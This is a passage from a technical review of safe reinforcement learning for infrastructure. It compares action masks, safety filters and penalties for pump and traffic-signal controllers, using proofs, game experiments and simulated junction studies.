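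According to their Proposition 1, a system that starts in a state with a permitted action has a sequence of permitted actions that keeps it within the rules until the end of the episode, which is one run of the task. The proof is by induction. Taking a permitted action in the first state leads to a state that satisfies the rules and also has a permitted action, and the same reasoning applies to each state that follows.

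The guarantee doesn't depend on the reward, the network or the amount of training. If the safety layer or mask lets only permitted actions through, a controller that picks commands at random complies as reliably as a fully trained one, so the guarantee also holds during training.

The end of the episode matters for equipment that runs continuously, because the last state of an episode doesn't need a permitted action. Suppose each simulated day ends at midnight and the check plans no further. It would allow the pump to stop at 23:45 with the tank at 2.3 metres, since the level would be exactly 2.0 at midnight. On a real tank, the pump's rest period would continue until 00:15 while the level kept falling. The check therefore needs a safe set with no time limit, or a plan that ends inside such a set.

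*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a similar induction with a stored plan. The filter accepts a command only if it finds a sequence of later commands that brings the system into a set of states where it can remain safe, and it stores that sequence. If a later proposal fails the check, the filter carries out the first stored command and moves the rest forward one step. A safe plan therefore exists at every decision, provided that the filter accepted the controller's first command. For many robots, the stored plan is to slow down. For the tank, it would be to wait until the rest period ends and then run the pump.

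### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the model covers the equipment's real behaviour, disturbances stay within known bounds, sensor readings are correct, the equipment carries out its commands, and at least one permitted command always exists.

The model can be simple, but it must include everything the real system might do that affects a rule. In the hot-water example, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the controller has to learn, but the check can ignore this because no rule refers to energy. The model of the invented tank assumes that a running pump at least keeps up with demand. If demand exceeds the pump's capacity during a heatwave, the level falls even with the pump on, and the thresholds in the table are wrong.

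Krasowski and colleagues recommend comparing the model with recordings of the real system. This can expose a model that is too narrow, but it can't rule out behaviour that no one has recorded. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues also depends on what its model includes. If the environment does something the model excludes, their game counts this as a win for the controller, so the proof doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards.

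Replacing the check with a learned estimate weakens the guarantee further. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two filters on a simulated car that had to stay inside a wall and, in one of two tasks, avoid pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action to test whether the car could still come to a safe stop, and it had no violations in five training runs on each task. The other used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than both methods that trained without a filter.

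**Disturbances.** *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the usual definition of a safe set under disturbances. For every state in the set, at least one command must keep the next state in the set under every disturbance in the assumed range. The same command must work for all these disturbances because the controller chooses it before knowing what demand will be.

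Krasowski and colleagues note that a hard guarantee is generally impossible if disturbances have no upper bound. A burst water main can drain a tank faster than any threshold allows for, so an operator would have to explicitly exclude that case from the guarantee. Designers of self-driving cars often make a similar exception by not counting a collision as the car's violation if other drivers made it unavoidable.

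If the gauge can read up to 5 centimetres too high, the pump may stop only at a reading of at least 2.65 metres. No fixed margin covers a gauge stuck at 2.7 metres, because its error grows as the tank empties. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the sensing system to be verified as well.

**Commands.** At the threshold of 2.6 metres, the tank reaches its minimum exactly when the rest period ends. If the pump then fails to start and a standby pump takes ten minutes to replace it, the level drops another 20 centimetres, so the threshold would have to be 2.8 metres. The check should time the rest period from the pump's feedback because, as with a minimum green, the clock should start when the change takes effect.

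### When every command breaks a rule

The fifth premise fails if no permitted command is left. Suppose the pump stops at 2.9 metres, which is correct if the level falls 3 centimetres a minute, but then a main bursts and the level falls 6 centimetres a minute. After 15 minutes it reaches 2.0 metres. Starting the pump at that point would cut its rest period short by 15 minutes, but leaving it off would let the level fall to 1.1 metres by the end of the rest period.

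Standard software doesn't handle this case sensibly. A mask that replaces every forbidden score with −100,000,000 gives both commands the same score, so softmax assigns each a probability of 50% and the program picks one at random. If the mask uses minus infinity, softmax divides zero by zero and returns no usable probabilities. A projection has no solution, and a fallback that assumes a permitted command exists has no command to return.

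The controller therefore needs a way to choose the least harmful violation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for self-driving cars that ranks the rules by priority and measures how badly each outcome breaks each rule. If the order is complete, the car compares outcomes on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

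Suppose the tank's minimum level ranks above the pump's rest, and that a running pump can hold the level steady despite the burst. Five minutes after the stop, the level is 2.6 metres and the controller can measure how fast it is falling. Starting the pump at 5, 10 or 15 minutes would keep the tank at 2.0 metres or more. Of these times, the rest rule favours 15 minutes, which cuts the rest by 15 minutes, compared with 25 for starting at 5. If the rule recorded only whether the rest was too short, all three times would be equally bad. If the rest ranked first, the pump would stay off for the full 30 minutes and the tank would fall to 1.1 metres.

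A strict order can also give absurd results, such as sacrificing the whole rest period, and perhaps the motor, to prevent a drop of one centimetre below the minimum. The operator could avoid this by splitting the minimum-level rule in two, ranking a 1.5-metre minimum above the rest period and a 2.0-metre minimum below it. Censi and colleagues also allow rules of equal rank, which a designer can combine using weights.

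The designer must fix the order before the controller starts work, partly because there may be no time to consult anyone once a conflict arises. The order also determines who bears the harm. In the example, the choice is between a damaged motor and a smaller reserve for firefighting, and a reward that covers only electricity costs accounts for neither. If nobody sets an order, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to write the mask.

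Censi and colleagues think national regulation should ideally set the priorities after public debate. Developers could then add their own rules at the bottom of the order without reversing any choice the regulation has settled. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) simulates a simple conflict in which one rule requires a car to stop for one second at a stop sign and another sets a minimum speed. The stop-sign rule ranks higher, so the car stops.

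Traffic signals already work under priorities of this kind. The pedestrian change interval gives people already on the crossing time to finish. According to the US National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD, 2013), the national manual prohibited shortening or omitting this interval for priority control, which typically serves buses, but permitted it for preemption, which typically serves trains and emergency vehicles. A learned controller would need the same distinction in its mask.

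### The price of caution

A designer who is unsure about demand can assume a wider range, but this leaves the controller fewer choices. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that wide bounds on the model's error shrink the safe set and restrict learning, while narrow bounds may fail to cover what the system really does, in which case the guarantee may not apply.

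Suppose the tank overflows at 3.5 metres. If the level can fall by 2 centimetres a minute, the controller may stop the pump anywhere between 2.6 and 3.5 metres, a range of 90 centimetres. At 3 centimetres a minute, the range shrinks to 60 centimetres. Also allowing for the gauge error and the slow standby pump raises the lowest permitted stopping level to 3.25 metres and leaves a range of at most 25 centimetres. Even without those two allowances, if the designer assumes a fall of 5 centimetres a minute, the controller may stop the pump only when the tank is exactly full.

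If the water level is assumed to fall by 6 centimetres a minute, the threshold would be 3.8 metres, which is above the top of the tank. The controller could then never stop the pump, but leaving it on would cause an overflow whenever demand was low. The safe set is empty, so under these assumptions no controller can guarantee both limits.

A cautious threshold also restricts the operator on ordinary days. If the threshold is 2.9 metres but the level usually falls by only 2 centimetres a minute, the tank is still at 2.3 metres when a pump that stopped at the threshold can restart. The operator can't plan to use those last 30 centimetres to delay pumping until electricity is cheaper. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious check may leave only trivial actions, such as keeping a car parked at the roadside forever.

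*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that this loss comes from excess caution, not from filtering itself. Its main theorem concerns a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could lead out of the largest possible safe set. If training finds the best policy with that filter in place, the filtered controller collects as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks a rule. The theorem compares the controller only with policies that obey the rules, so obeying them can still reduce the reward. It also assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time. If a new housing estate raised demand on the tank, the operator would have to recompute the safe set.

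### How a safe set can grow

Better information can remove much of the restriction that caution adds. If records and knowledge of the network support a limit of 2 centimetres a minute at night and 3 by day, the threshold can be 2.6 metres for any rest period that falls entirely within the night. Better equipment has the same effect, since a motor that needs only 20 minutes of rest would lower the daytime threshold from 2.9 metres to 2.6.

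Fisac and colleagues automated this kind of learning for a small drone practising vertical flight near the ground. They used a statistical model and flight data to estimate how far the real forces differed from the simple physical model, so the safe set could expand where the data justified it. The safety controller also took over when measurements did not match the model. When a fan created an unfamiliar disturbance, this takeover kept the drone away from the region where the model had become unreliable. Without it, the drone could hit the ground.

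A bound estimated from data gives high confidence but not certainty. Years of records without a burst main do not prove that one can't happen. Checking the model during operation helps, but the warning may come too late to prevent a violation. For example, if the water level is 2.9 metres when the pump stops and 2.7 metres five minutes later, the assumed maximum fall of 3 centimetres a minute must be wrong, because it would have kept the level at or above 2.75. The pump still has to rest for another 25 minutes, so the warning helps with this stop only if the order of priority allows an early restart.

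Some safe sets are small only because of how the designer computed them. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) starts with a filter that simulates a backup controller for a fixed time and requires the system to end in a known safe region. The method adds regions where the simulation may end. With the same simulation time, the filter can accept every state it accepted before, and possibly more, without weakening the proof.

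### The guarantees compared

In this table, "the five premises" are the ones that the proof by induction assumes.

| Method | Does the guarantee hold in training? | At every step or on average? | What it assumes | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No | At every step, but only for an optimal policy | A large enough weight, an optimal policy and a start in the safe set | Aggregate rules that are real trade-offs; state rules with no reliable model |
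| Adjusted penalty | No | On average over the long run | Bounded costs, a policy that meets every limit with some margin, and weights that keep adjusting in use | Aggregate rules |
| Mask | Yes | At every step | The five premises, and time to check every available command | Command rules, including totals tracked with a counter; state rules if the safe set is known and there are few commands |
| Replacement or projection | Yes | At every step | The five premises, and a permitted substitute that the layer can find in time | State rules, especially with numerical commands; command rules |

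## How penalties and restrictions change learning

A mask keeps an untrained controller within the rules as reliably as a trained one, so a masked controller's compliance can't be used to judge how fast it learns or how well it eventually performs. The best-known evidence on how masks affect learning and performance comes from a computer game.

### A resource-gathering game

Huang and Ontañón trained controllers to gather resources in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. A worker earns 1 point for picking up a resource and another for bringing it to the base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the controller picks a unit, a type of action and details such as a direction. It picks the unit by choosing a square on the map. Usually only two units can take useful commands, so a random square is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

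The experiment compared a mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point for each invalid action. The researchers trained every combination of method and map size with four random seeds, for 500,000 steps of proximal policy optimization. The table gives the average points per game at the end of training. The last column gives the masked controllers' scores after the researchers removed the mask.

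| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 17.4 |

A score of 40 counted as solving the task. The masked controllers reached it on every map, even though their mask covered only the choice of units, so they could still issue other invalid commands, such as harvesting in an empty direction. They earned their first point within 250 to 400 steps, while the penalised controllers needed 7,000 to 9,600 steps on the largest map.

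Each setting had only four runs, but the gap between 40 and 1 is too wide to be due to chance. On the three larger maps, the differences are too small to rank the penalties. The smallest map gives clearer evidence that the size of the penalty matters, since the controllers solved the task with a penalty of 0.01 and earned nothing with a penalty of 1.

On the 10×10 map, controllers without a penalty chose an invalid unit in about 193 of 200 steps. Controllers with any of the three positive penalties hardly ever did so by the end, but they also gathered almost nothing.

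### How a penalty can teach inaction

In µRTS, a controller can choose an action that does nothing. Suppose this action earns 0, and an untrained controller's attempts to harvest succeed one time in 50, earning 1 point, and break a rule the other 49 times. With a penalty of $w$, the average attempt earns $0.02 - 0.98w$. This is slightly positive for a penalty of 0.01, but −0.08 for a penalty of 0.1 and −0.96 for a penalty of 1. Until the controller can tell good attempts from bad ones, any penalty above about 0.02 makes doing nothing the better choice. Training then makes all attempts rarer, including the successful ones, so the controller loses the experience it could use to learn the difference.

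At the two-phase junction, "keep" is the closest equivalent to doing nothing. A penalty weight of 15,000 was enough to make every optimal policy respect the minimum green. But an untrained controller that chooses between "keep" and "change" with equal probability ends three in four greens too early. Each change therefore brings an average penalty of 11,250, which far outweighs any reduction in delay, so the controller first learns to avoid changing. If separate equipment enforces the maximum green, the controller may settle into 60-second greens on both roads, which break no rule but cause needless queues.

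To recover, the controller has to learn that a change at 10 seconds carries no penalty. This is easy if the state includes the elapsed green time. Otherwise, the controller cannot tell early changes from late ones. Two of the 12 decisions before the maximum green time come too early, so even a controller that rarely changes the signal would incur an average penalty of 2,500 per voluntary change. Its best policy would then probably be to wait for the maximum every time.

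A large penalty also makes smaller differences in reward harder to detect. Training programs often divide rewards by their recent spread, as Huang and Ontañón's did. If penalties of 15,000 determine that spread, a difference of 40 vehicle-seconds between two permitted commands amounts to less than 0.3% of one penalty, and random variation in traffic can easily exceed it. A penalty large enough to protect the rule in theory therefore makes the optimal policy harder to find.

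Penalties don't always reduce a controller's performance. In the drone task from the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, penalizing each correction made by the safety layer raised the reward. However, the safety layer was already preventing violations, so the penalty could stay small.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, attribute the problem to mixing two kinds of information. Whether a command is permitted in a given state is a fixed fact that one attempt can reveal, while rewards vary randomly and require many samples. A penalty adds the two together, so the controller learns what is permitted as slowly as it learns the rewards. The two-phase junction has only six forbidden combinations of state and command: "change" at 0 and 5 seconds of green and "keep" at 60, in each of the two phases. A program that recorded every violation and never repeated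 one would break the rules at most six times, whereas a penalised policy lowers the probability of each violation gradually and may repeat it thousands of times.

Reboul and colleagues study problems where the designer doesn't know the mask, for example because checking one change to a building's design takes a long simulation. Their algorithm keeps every version of the mask that fits the evidence so far and acts on the most favourable one. They bound the number of mistakes by the number of independent features that describe the mask. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because the only way to find the permitted action among many is to try them. Some mistakes are therefore unavoidable when the rule is unknown, but a controller doesn't need to learn a minimum green time this way, because the signal's timing plan specifies it before training starts.

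### How permitted actions disappear

Zabounidis and colleagues propose another reason training without a mask goes badly. When a controller tries a forbidden action, training lowers that action's score in that state. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, the score also falls in states the controller has not reached yet, including those where the action is permitted and necessary.

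In their analysis, each score is a product, $h(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features that the network's last hidden layer computes for state $s$, and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. Lowering action $a$'s score in a visited state subtracts a multiple of that state's features from $w_a$, which also lowers the action's score in any other state with similar features.

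The theorem concerns a state $s^*$ that the controller has not yet visited, where action $a$ is permitted. It has two conditions:

- **Forbidden actions are worse.** In every visited state, action $a$ is forbidden, and its long-run value is lower than that of the best permitted action by some positive margin.
- **Features overlap.** The features of $s^*$ have a positive product with the average features of the visited states, weighted by how strongly training lowers the action's score in each.

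If all $n$ actions start with equal probability and both conditions hold throughout, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's score at $s^*$. The proof uses the fact that each update's changes to the scores add up to zero over all actions. Since the average score stays the same, the sum of exponentials in the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. Action $a$ therefore has an exponential that has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-K_T}$, divided by a sum that is at least as large as before.

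A junction might have eight phases, one of which serves trams leaving a depot and may run only when a tram is waiting. In this example, no tram appears in the first 1,000 updates of training. Calling the phase without a tram brings a penalty, so the first condition holds. The queues on the roads look much the same with or without a tram, so the second probably holds too. If each update lowers the phase's score by 0.005 in the state with a tram, the score falls by 5 in total, and the phase's probability falls from 12.5% to at most 0.08%. With a decision every 5 seconds, the first tram would wait at least 99 minutes on average before the controller tried the phase, unless further training or another rule intervened.

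The bound is exponential in $K_T$, but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each update's effect is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so suppression slows as the action becomes rare there. The effect is also proportional to how much worse the action is than average, so a larger penalty suppresses the action faster, other things being equal.

An entropy bonus sets a floor under the probability, but a very low one. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ per step and the temperature is $\alpha$, the floor is

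$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

With a maximum reward of 1, a temperature of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the floor is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to give any practical protection. Raising the temperature raises the floor but makes the controller act more randomly everywhere.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the idea in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The action "descend" is valid only on a staircase, after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" when it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within the first 50 million of a billion training steps, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, the probability was between 50% and 100%. In a corridor game with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door when one could be opened fell from 9% to below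 0.1% without a mask.

The final scores differed much less. In Craftax, the best-performing type of network averaged 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and a simpler network averaged 26.9 without and 30.4 with. Suppression delayed learning, but the controllers largely recovered once they had reached enough staircases. Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing and carry no penalty, so these results concern training without a mask more than training with a penalty.

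A designer can reduce suppression without a mask by making the rare situation common early in training. In Craftax, the controller has to play well to reach a staircase, but trams arrive at a junction regardless of what the signal does, so the designer can schedule one in the first simulated hour. The designer can also schedule a burst main or an unusually hot day, if they have anticipated it.

### What a mask fails to teach

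Masking avoids suppression because it leaves the scores of forbidden actions unchanged. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that, in factory scheduling, training lowers the scores of permitted actions that turn out badly but not those of forbidden actions. A forbidden action can then end up with the highest score, which does no harm while the mask is in place.

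The last column of the µRTS table shows the results after Huang and Ontañón removed the mask. The controllers kept most of their score on the smallest map and less than half on the two largest. They still did better than the penalised controllers, except on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01. But they chose an invalid unit in about 81 of 200 steps on the smallest map and about 151 on the largest.

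Huang and Ontañón also tested naive masking, their term for the mistake of drawing actions with the mask but computing the update without it. The final scores were surprisingly good: 60 on the smallest map, where the controller learned to cross the map for extra resources, 40 on the next two and 38.5 on the largest. Someone who checked only these scores could miss the error. But each update changed the policy far more than with correct masking, and learning slowed as the maps grew. On the largest map, the controller needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% with correct masking.

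The drop was much steeper in Craftax, where masked controllers went from 45.6 to −0.9 without the true mask. The controller that Zabounidis and colleagues also trained to predict valid actions scored 48.8 with the true mask and about 11% less, 43.2, with its own predictions. They report a loss of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the controller that trained without a mask.

The extra training also seemed to raise the score, since 48.8 is higher than the 45.6 of ordinary masking. This happened with only one of the three network types in Craftax. With the other two, the controller with the predictor scored slightly lower than the ordinary masked one when both used the true mask.

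The predictions were 99% accurate. If a signal decides every 5 seconds and the predictor is wrong about 1% of the chosen commands, it would make about 170 errors a day. Some would needlessly block a permitted change, but others could allow a forbidden one, so compliance would no longer be guaranteed. A predictor is more useful alongside a true mask than as a replacement for it, because engineers could compare the two to find situations that the network has not learned to distinguish.

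### Numerical commands

The master's thesis *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared penalties with restrictions for numerical commands. A simulated vehicle crosses a square map towards a goal in steps of fixed length. Before each step, the controller chooses a turn of up to 110 degrees to either side. Obstacles rule out some angles, so the permitted angles often form several separate intervals.

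After 800,000 training steps with four moving obstacles, the controllers faced maps with 14 obstacles. The table shows the share of 240 test runs that reached the goal:

| Method | Proximal policy optimization | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 7% | 34% |
| Random replacement | 83% | 95% |
| Projection | 95% | 95% |
| Mask for numerical commands | 86% | 99% |

The comparison is uneven because penalised controllers lost 20 points for a violation and their run ended. They had to complete the whole route without an error, while a restricted controller could propose forbidden angles all the way and still arrive. This is a fair way to count for equipment where one violation is unacceptable, but it exaggerates the gap in how well the controllers had learned to navigate. The gap was also much smaller with only one obstacle, where TD3 with a penalty earned an average of 107 points and the best method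 earned 115.

In another experiment, the controllers were trained without obstacles and then tested with 14. This resembles tightening a rule after a controller is in service. The restrictions still prevented every collision, but most of the controllers could no longer find the goal. Proximal policy optimization with projection succeeded in 49% of runs. Some controllers circled because each correction returned them to a similar place, where they output the same forbidden angle again.

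Deep Q-learning with a mask over nine fixed directions had a 97.5% success rate. It estimates a value for every direction, so when the mask removes the best one, the next best is already available. A network that computes a single angle provides no alternative if the mask rules that angle out. The thesis also tested a mask over fixed directions with proximal policy optimization, but poor settings spoiled that run, so the advantage may come from Q-learning as much as from the mask.

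### From games to signals and pumps

Failure to find a first reward, the main problem in µRTS, should rarely occur in traffic-signal control, because the controller has few commands to choose from and receives a reward at every step instead of after a rare success. A signal has perhaps eight phases, and the two-phase junction has two commands. Even the coin-tossing controller at that junction issues a permitted command in more than 60% of its decisions, compared with the one time in 288 that a random choice of unit is valid on the largest µRTS map.

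The available results for small sets of actions support this, although none comes from infrastructure. In a version of Craftax with 17 actions, the best-performing type of network in the full game scored 19.2 without a mask and 18.9 with one. In the corridor game, controllers reached the full score of 1 after 84% of their training without a mask and 63% with one. At a signal, a mask may therefore save some training time without producing a noticeably better controller, and training in simulation takes few resources.

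A large set of commands makes an infrastructure controller resemble the game µRTS only if the rules forbid most of them. The corridor controller has 152 combinations of phase and green time and can never choose the 38 that repeat the previous phase, so a random choice among all 152 would be permitted three times in four. A waterworks that switches 20 pumps at once has over a million combinations. If pressure limits and rest periods permit only a few of them, the waterworks is closer to µRTS, and a penalised controller may spend most of its training trying forbidden combinations.

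Forbidden commands also have different effects in the games and in signal control. In the games, an invalid action wastes a turn, which makes it worse than a useful action even without a penalty. If a simulated signal ignores an early "change", the command has the same effect as "keep" and does not meet the first condition of the suppression theorem. If the simulator carries out the command, the early change may reduce delay, which would make it better than "keep". During a minimum green, only the penalty makes the forbidden command worse than "keep". A larger penalty may also do more to discourage changes a few seconds later, when they are permitted.

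Game scores also don't measure the harm a rule is meant to prevent. On the smallest µRTS map, a controller kept 84% of its score after its mask was removed, but it chose an invalid unit in two out of five steps. A traffic signal controller that broke rules at that rate could turn lights green too early hundreds of times an hour while average delay changed only modestly. Comparisons of infrastructure controllers therefore have to count violations separately from reward.

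Masked controllers can lose competence without the mask even when they don't have hundreds of actions to choose from. In the corridor game, which has only 11 actions, they fell from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3 when they lost the true mask. If a signal's mask program fails, the junction should therefore switch to a fixed timing plan instead of running the network without a mask.

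## Comparisons on traffic signals, buildings and electric loads

The comparisons closest to real equipment come from simulated road junctions, commercial buildings and a company's electricity demand. Only some include a penalty. Others compare two restrictions, or a restricted controller with ordinary control.

### Two restrictions at the Lemgo junction

In 2022, Müller and Sabatelli tested three designs on their simulation of the Lemgo junction, with traffic measured in an afternoon rush hour. All three used proximal policy optimization and a reward that falls with queues, waiting times and stops. They differed in how they dealt with forbidden phases:

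- The first had a safety layer. If the controller chose a forbidden phase, the layer kept the current phase, or moved to the next one if the current phase had reached its maximum time.
- The second had a mask for the safety rules.
- The third had a mask for the safety rules and the comfort rules, such as the ban on green–red–green.

Each design was trained with the same five random seeds, and every trained controller was tested in ten simulated runs. None of the designs could carry out a forbidden phase change and none used a penalty, so the experiment compares replacement with masking and provides no evidence about penalties.

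| | Safety layer | Safety mask | Safety and comfort mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, average of best three | −749 | −707 | −750 |
| Reward, average of all five | −963 | −721 | −757 |
| Reward, worst of five | −1,332 | −758 | −771 |
| Longest vehicle wait, best three | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Longest pedestrian wait, best three | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |

In training, two of the five controllers with the safety layer got stuck at a reward of about −3,000 per episode. The other three, and all five with the safety mask, reached about −1,800. The mask also made learning faster. Three of its five controllers passed −2,000 within about 2.4 million steps, while three of the five with the safety layer needed about 4.3 million.

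Averaging only the best three of the five runs leaves out both failures. This is reasonable if a designer trains five controllers and installs the best one. In that case, the mask improves the reward by about 7%. The two failures matter more to a designer who trains only one controller.

Müller and Sabatelli attribute the mask's advantage to the smaller number of actions, which makes exploration more efficient. The result also fits the warning by Krasowski and colleagues that replacement can cause problems for proximal policy optimization. Early in training, the reward of the masked controllers dropped sharply, in one case to about −10,500, before it recovered. This drop remains unexplained, and it did not occur in the controllers with the safety layer. Such a drop does no harm in a simulation, but a controller that learned on a real street would cause long queues during that period.

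### Who waits when every rule is met

With the safety mask, the longest vehicle wait was 9 seconds shorter than with the safety layer, but the longest pedestrian wait was almost 5 seconds longer. Both designs obeyed the same rules, which guarantee pedestrians enough time to cross once the light is green but do not limit how long they wait for it.

Müller and Sabatelli's reward counts one second of waiting in a traffic lane as much as four seconds at a pedestrian crossing, so a controller that gets better at maximising it may make pedestrians wait longer. Pedestrian waits also varied across the five runs with the safety mask. They were 19 to 22 seconds in three runs and about 15 seconds in the other two. A city that wants to limit pedestrian waits has to give them more weight in the reward or write the limit as a separate rule.

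The comfort rules made the average reward of the best three controllers about 6% worse. Four of the five controllers with only the safety mask scored better than every controller with the comfort rules, so the difference is probably not due to chance. However, the reward doesn't measure the rules' main intended benefit, which is less driver stress.

The extra rules also brought the pedestrian wait back down to 14.8 seconds and made the five controllers more alike, reducing the standard deviation in reward from 23 to 9. Müller and Sabatelli conclude that designers need to balance such rules against performance.

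### Penalties and masks at the same signal

Two studies tested both a penalty and a mask at a simulated traffic signal. The master's thesis *Advancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Traffic Signal Control* (Ceton, 2024) used a four-way junction with a minimum green of 7 seconds and a yellow of 3 seconds. Some controllers had a mask. Ten others were penalized for every forbidden choice, by 1 to 5 points if they made a decision every 5 seconds and by 0.2 to 1 point if they made one every second.

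Ceton considered a penalty alone too dangerous, because traffic signals allow no errors. The penalised controllers therefore also had an override that repeated the last permitted action whenever they chose a forbidden one, so the test compares a mask with a penalty plus an override. From the work as a whole, Ceton concludes that a mask can enforce the timing rules without harming performance.

Ceton also compared the mask with the override alone. When the controllers made a decision every second, vehicles lost an average of 29.3 seconds with the override and 28.5 with the mask. When each controller trained in several simulations at once, the averages were 28.3 seconds with the override and 28.2 with the mask. Ceton considers the differences small enough to be coincidental.

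The mask's advantage was thus much smaller than at Lemgo, possibly because Ceton's junction had simpler rules. Its controller could switch from any phase to any other once the minimum times had passed, so most forbidden choices were switches made too early. At Lemgo, the controller also had to learn which phases could follow which.

*Multimodal Traffic Signal Control via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Nousch et al., 2024) compared a mask with an adjusted penalty at a simulated junction used by trams, buses and cars. The penalty was for emergency braking, which was scored as 1 when the signal turned yellow and a vehicle within 40 metres of the stop line braked as hard as it could. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs roughly 40 metres to stop.

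One network estimated the long-run reward $Q$ of each phase and another its long-run braking cost $Q_C$. The controller chose the phase with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ increased whenever the average cost exceeded a threshold. Over ten simulated hours, made up of 100 random traffic patterns of six minutes each, this controller caused 48 emergency brakings, compared with 76 for the masked one. (Zhou and colleagues give the difference as 22, but their own counts differ by 28.)

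The result favours the penalty, but the two methods had different tasks. The penalty acted directly on emergency braking. Zhou and colleagues don't list the rules in the mask, and a mask that enforces only minimum times works the same wherever the cars are. They assume the controller receives every vehicle's position and speed, so a designer could also forbid "change" while a fast car is within 40 metres. But in heavy traffic a fast car would nearly always be that close, so the green would run to its maximum and the change might still force someone to brake.

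Neither controller avoided emergency braking completely. The comparison supports using a penalty alongside the mask to address harm that the mask doesn't cover.

Other traffic-signal designs combine several methods. Zhou and colleagues describe SafeLight, by Du and colleagues, as a safety module that designers can build into the action space, the reward, the training loss or any combination of these. Chen's *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation* (2025) combines a mask and projection with an extra term in the training loss that rewards imitation.

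### Frequent phase changes

Zhou and colleagues also raise an objection to masks. They write that an earlier bus-priority controller, which masked only some of the invalid actions, could change phase too often and had difficulty satisfying all its constraints at once.

A mask leaves this problem open because it forbids early changes but does not discourage permitted ones. At the two-phase junction, a controller that changed at every permitted opportunity would obey every rule and complete a cycle in 30 seconds. Clearance intervals would take up 10 of those seconds, so the junction would move no new traffic for a third of the time. A controller that used 60-second greens would also obey every rule, but clearance would take up only 8% of its cycle.

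A designer can raise the minimum green or subtract a small amount from the reward each time the signal changes. A minimum green of 20 seconds would cut the clearance share to 20%, but it would also apply when one road is empty and the other is full. A penalty lets the controller change early when enough cars are waiting to justify it. A penalty therefore suits this trade-off well, and the mask can still enforce the minimum green that safety requires.

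Frequent decisions can also harm performance without a mask. Ceton tested intervals of 1 to 9 seconds between decisions with the override in place and found that 4 to 6 seconds worked best. Vehicles lost an average of 28.8 seconds when the controller decided every second and 25.4 seconds when it decided every 6 seconds. The loss rose to 30.6 seconds at the 9-second interval, although Ceton suspects that this controller had not finished learning.

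### Full signal rules and changed demand

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tests a masked controller under the full ring-and-barrier rules. The baseline was actuated control, the usual method in practice, which extends or ends a green according to vehicle detectors. The researchers optimised the baseline separately for each traffic pattern and gave it the same minimum greens and clearance times as the learned controller, so the comparison measures what learning adds under the same rules.

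One controller was trained on a single traffic pattern, A, and another on patterns A, B and C. On pattern A, both reduced the average delay of every movement by 11% to 32% compared with actuated control. The controller trained on three patterns performed as well, or nearly as well, as the one trained only on A.

The researchers then tested both controllers on patterns that neither had seen. They measured how much two patterns differ on a scale where 0 means identical:

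- **Pattern D** differs from A by 0.603. The controller trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both straight ahead and turning left. The other controller did better than actuated control on most movements.
- **Pattern E** differs from A by only 0.216. Both controllers did better than actuated control on most movements, though not for westbound through traffic.
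- **Pattern F** differs from A by 0.455. The controller trained on three patterns did much better than the other on the busiest movements.

These results support training on varied traffic, but the figure of 0.603 overstates how hard the test was for the second controller, whose training included pattern B, which differs from D by 0.349. The paper concludes that this controller consistently outperformed actuated control, yet on pattern D it caused slightly longer delays for northbound and southbound left turns. Only 60 vehicles an hour made each of these turns, so they had little effect on a reward that adds up everyone's delay. Like the pedestrians at Lemgo, these drivers would need a separate limit to protect them.

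Unfamiliar traffic affected delay but not compliance, because a mask doesn't depend on training. Unfamiliar traffic might have affected both under a penalty, but the study trained no penalised or unmasked controller to test this.

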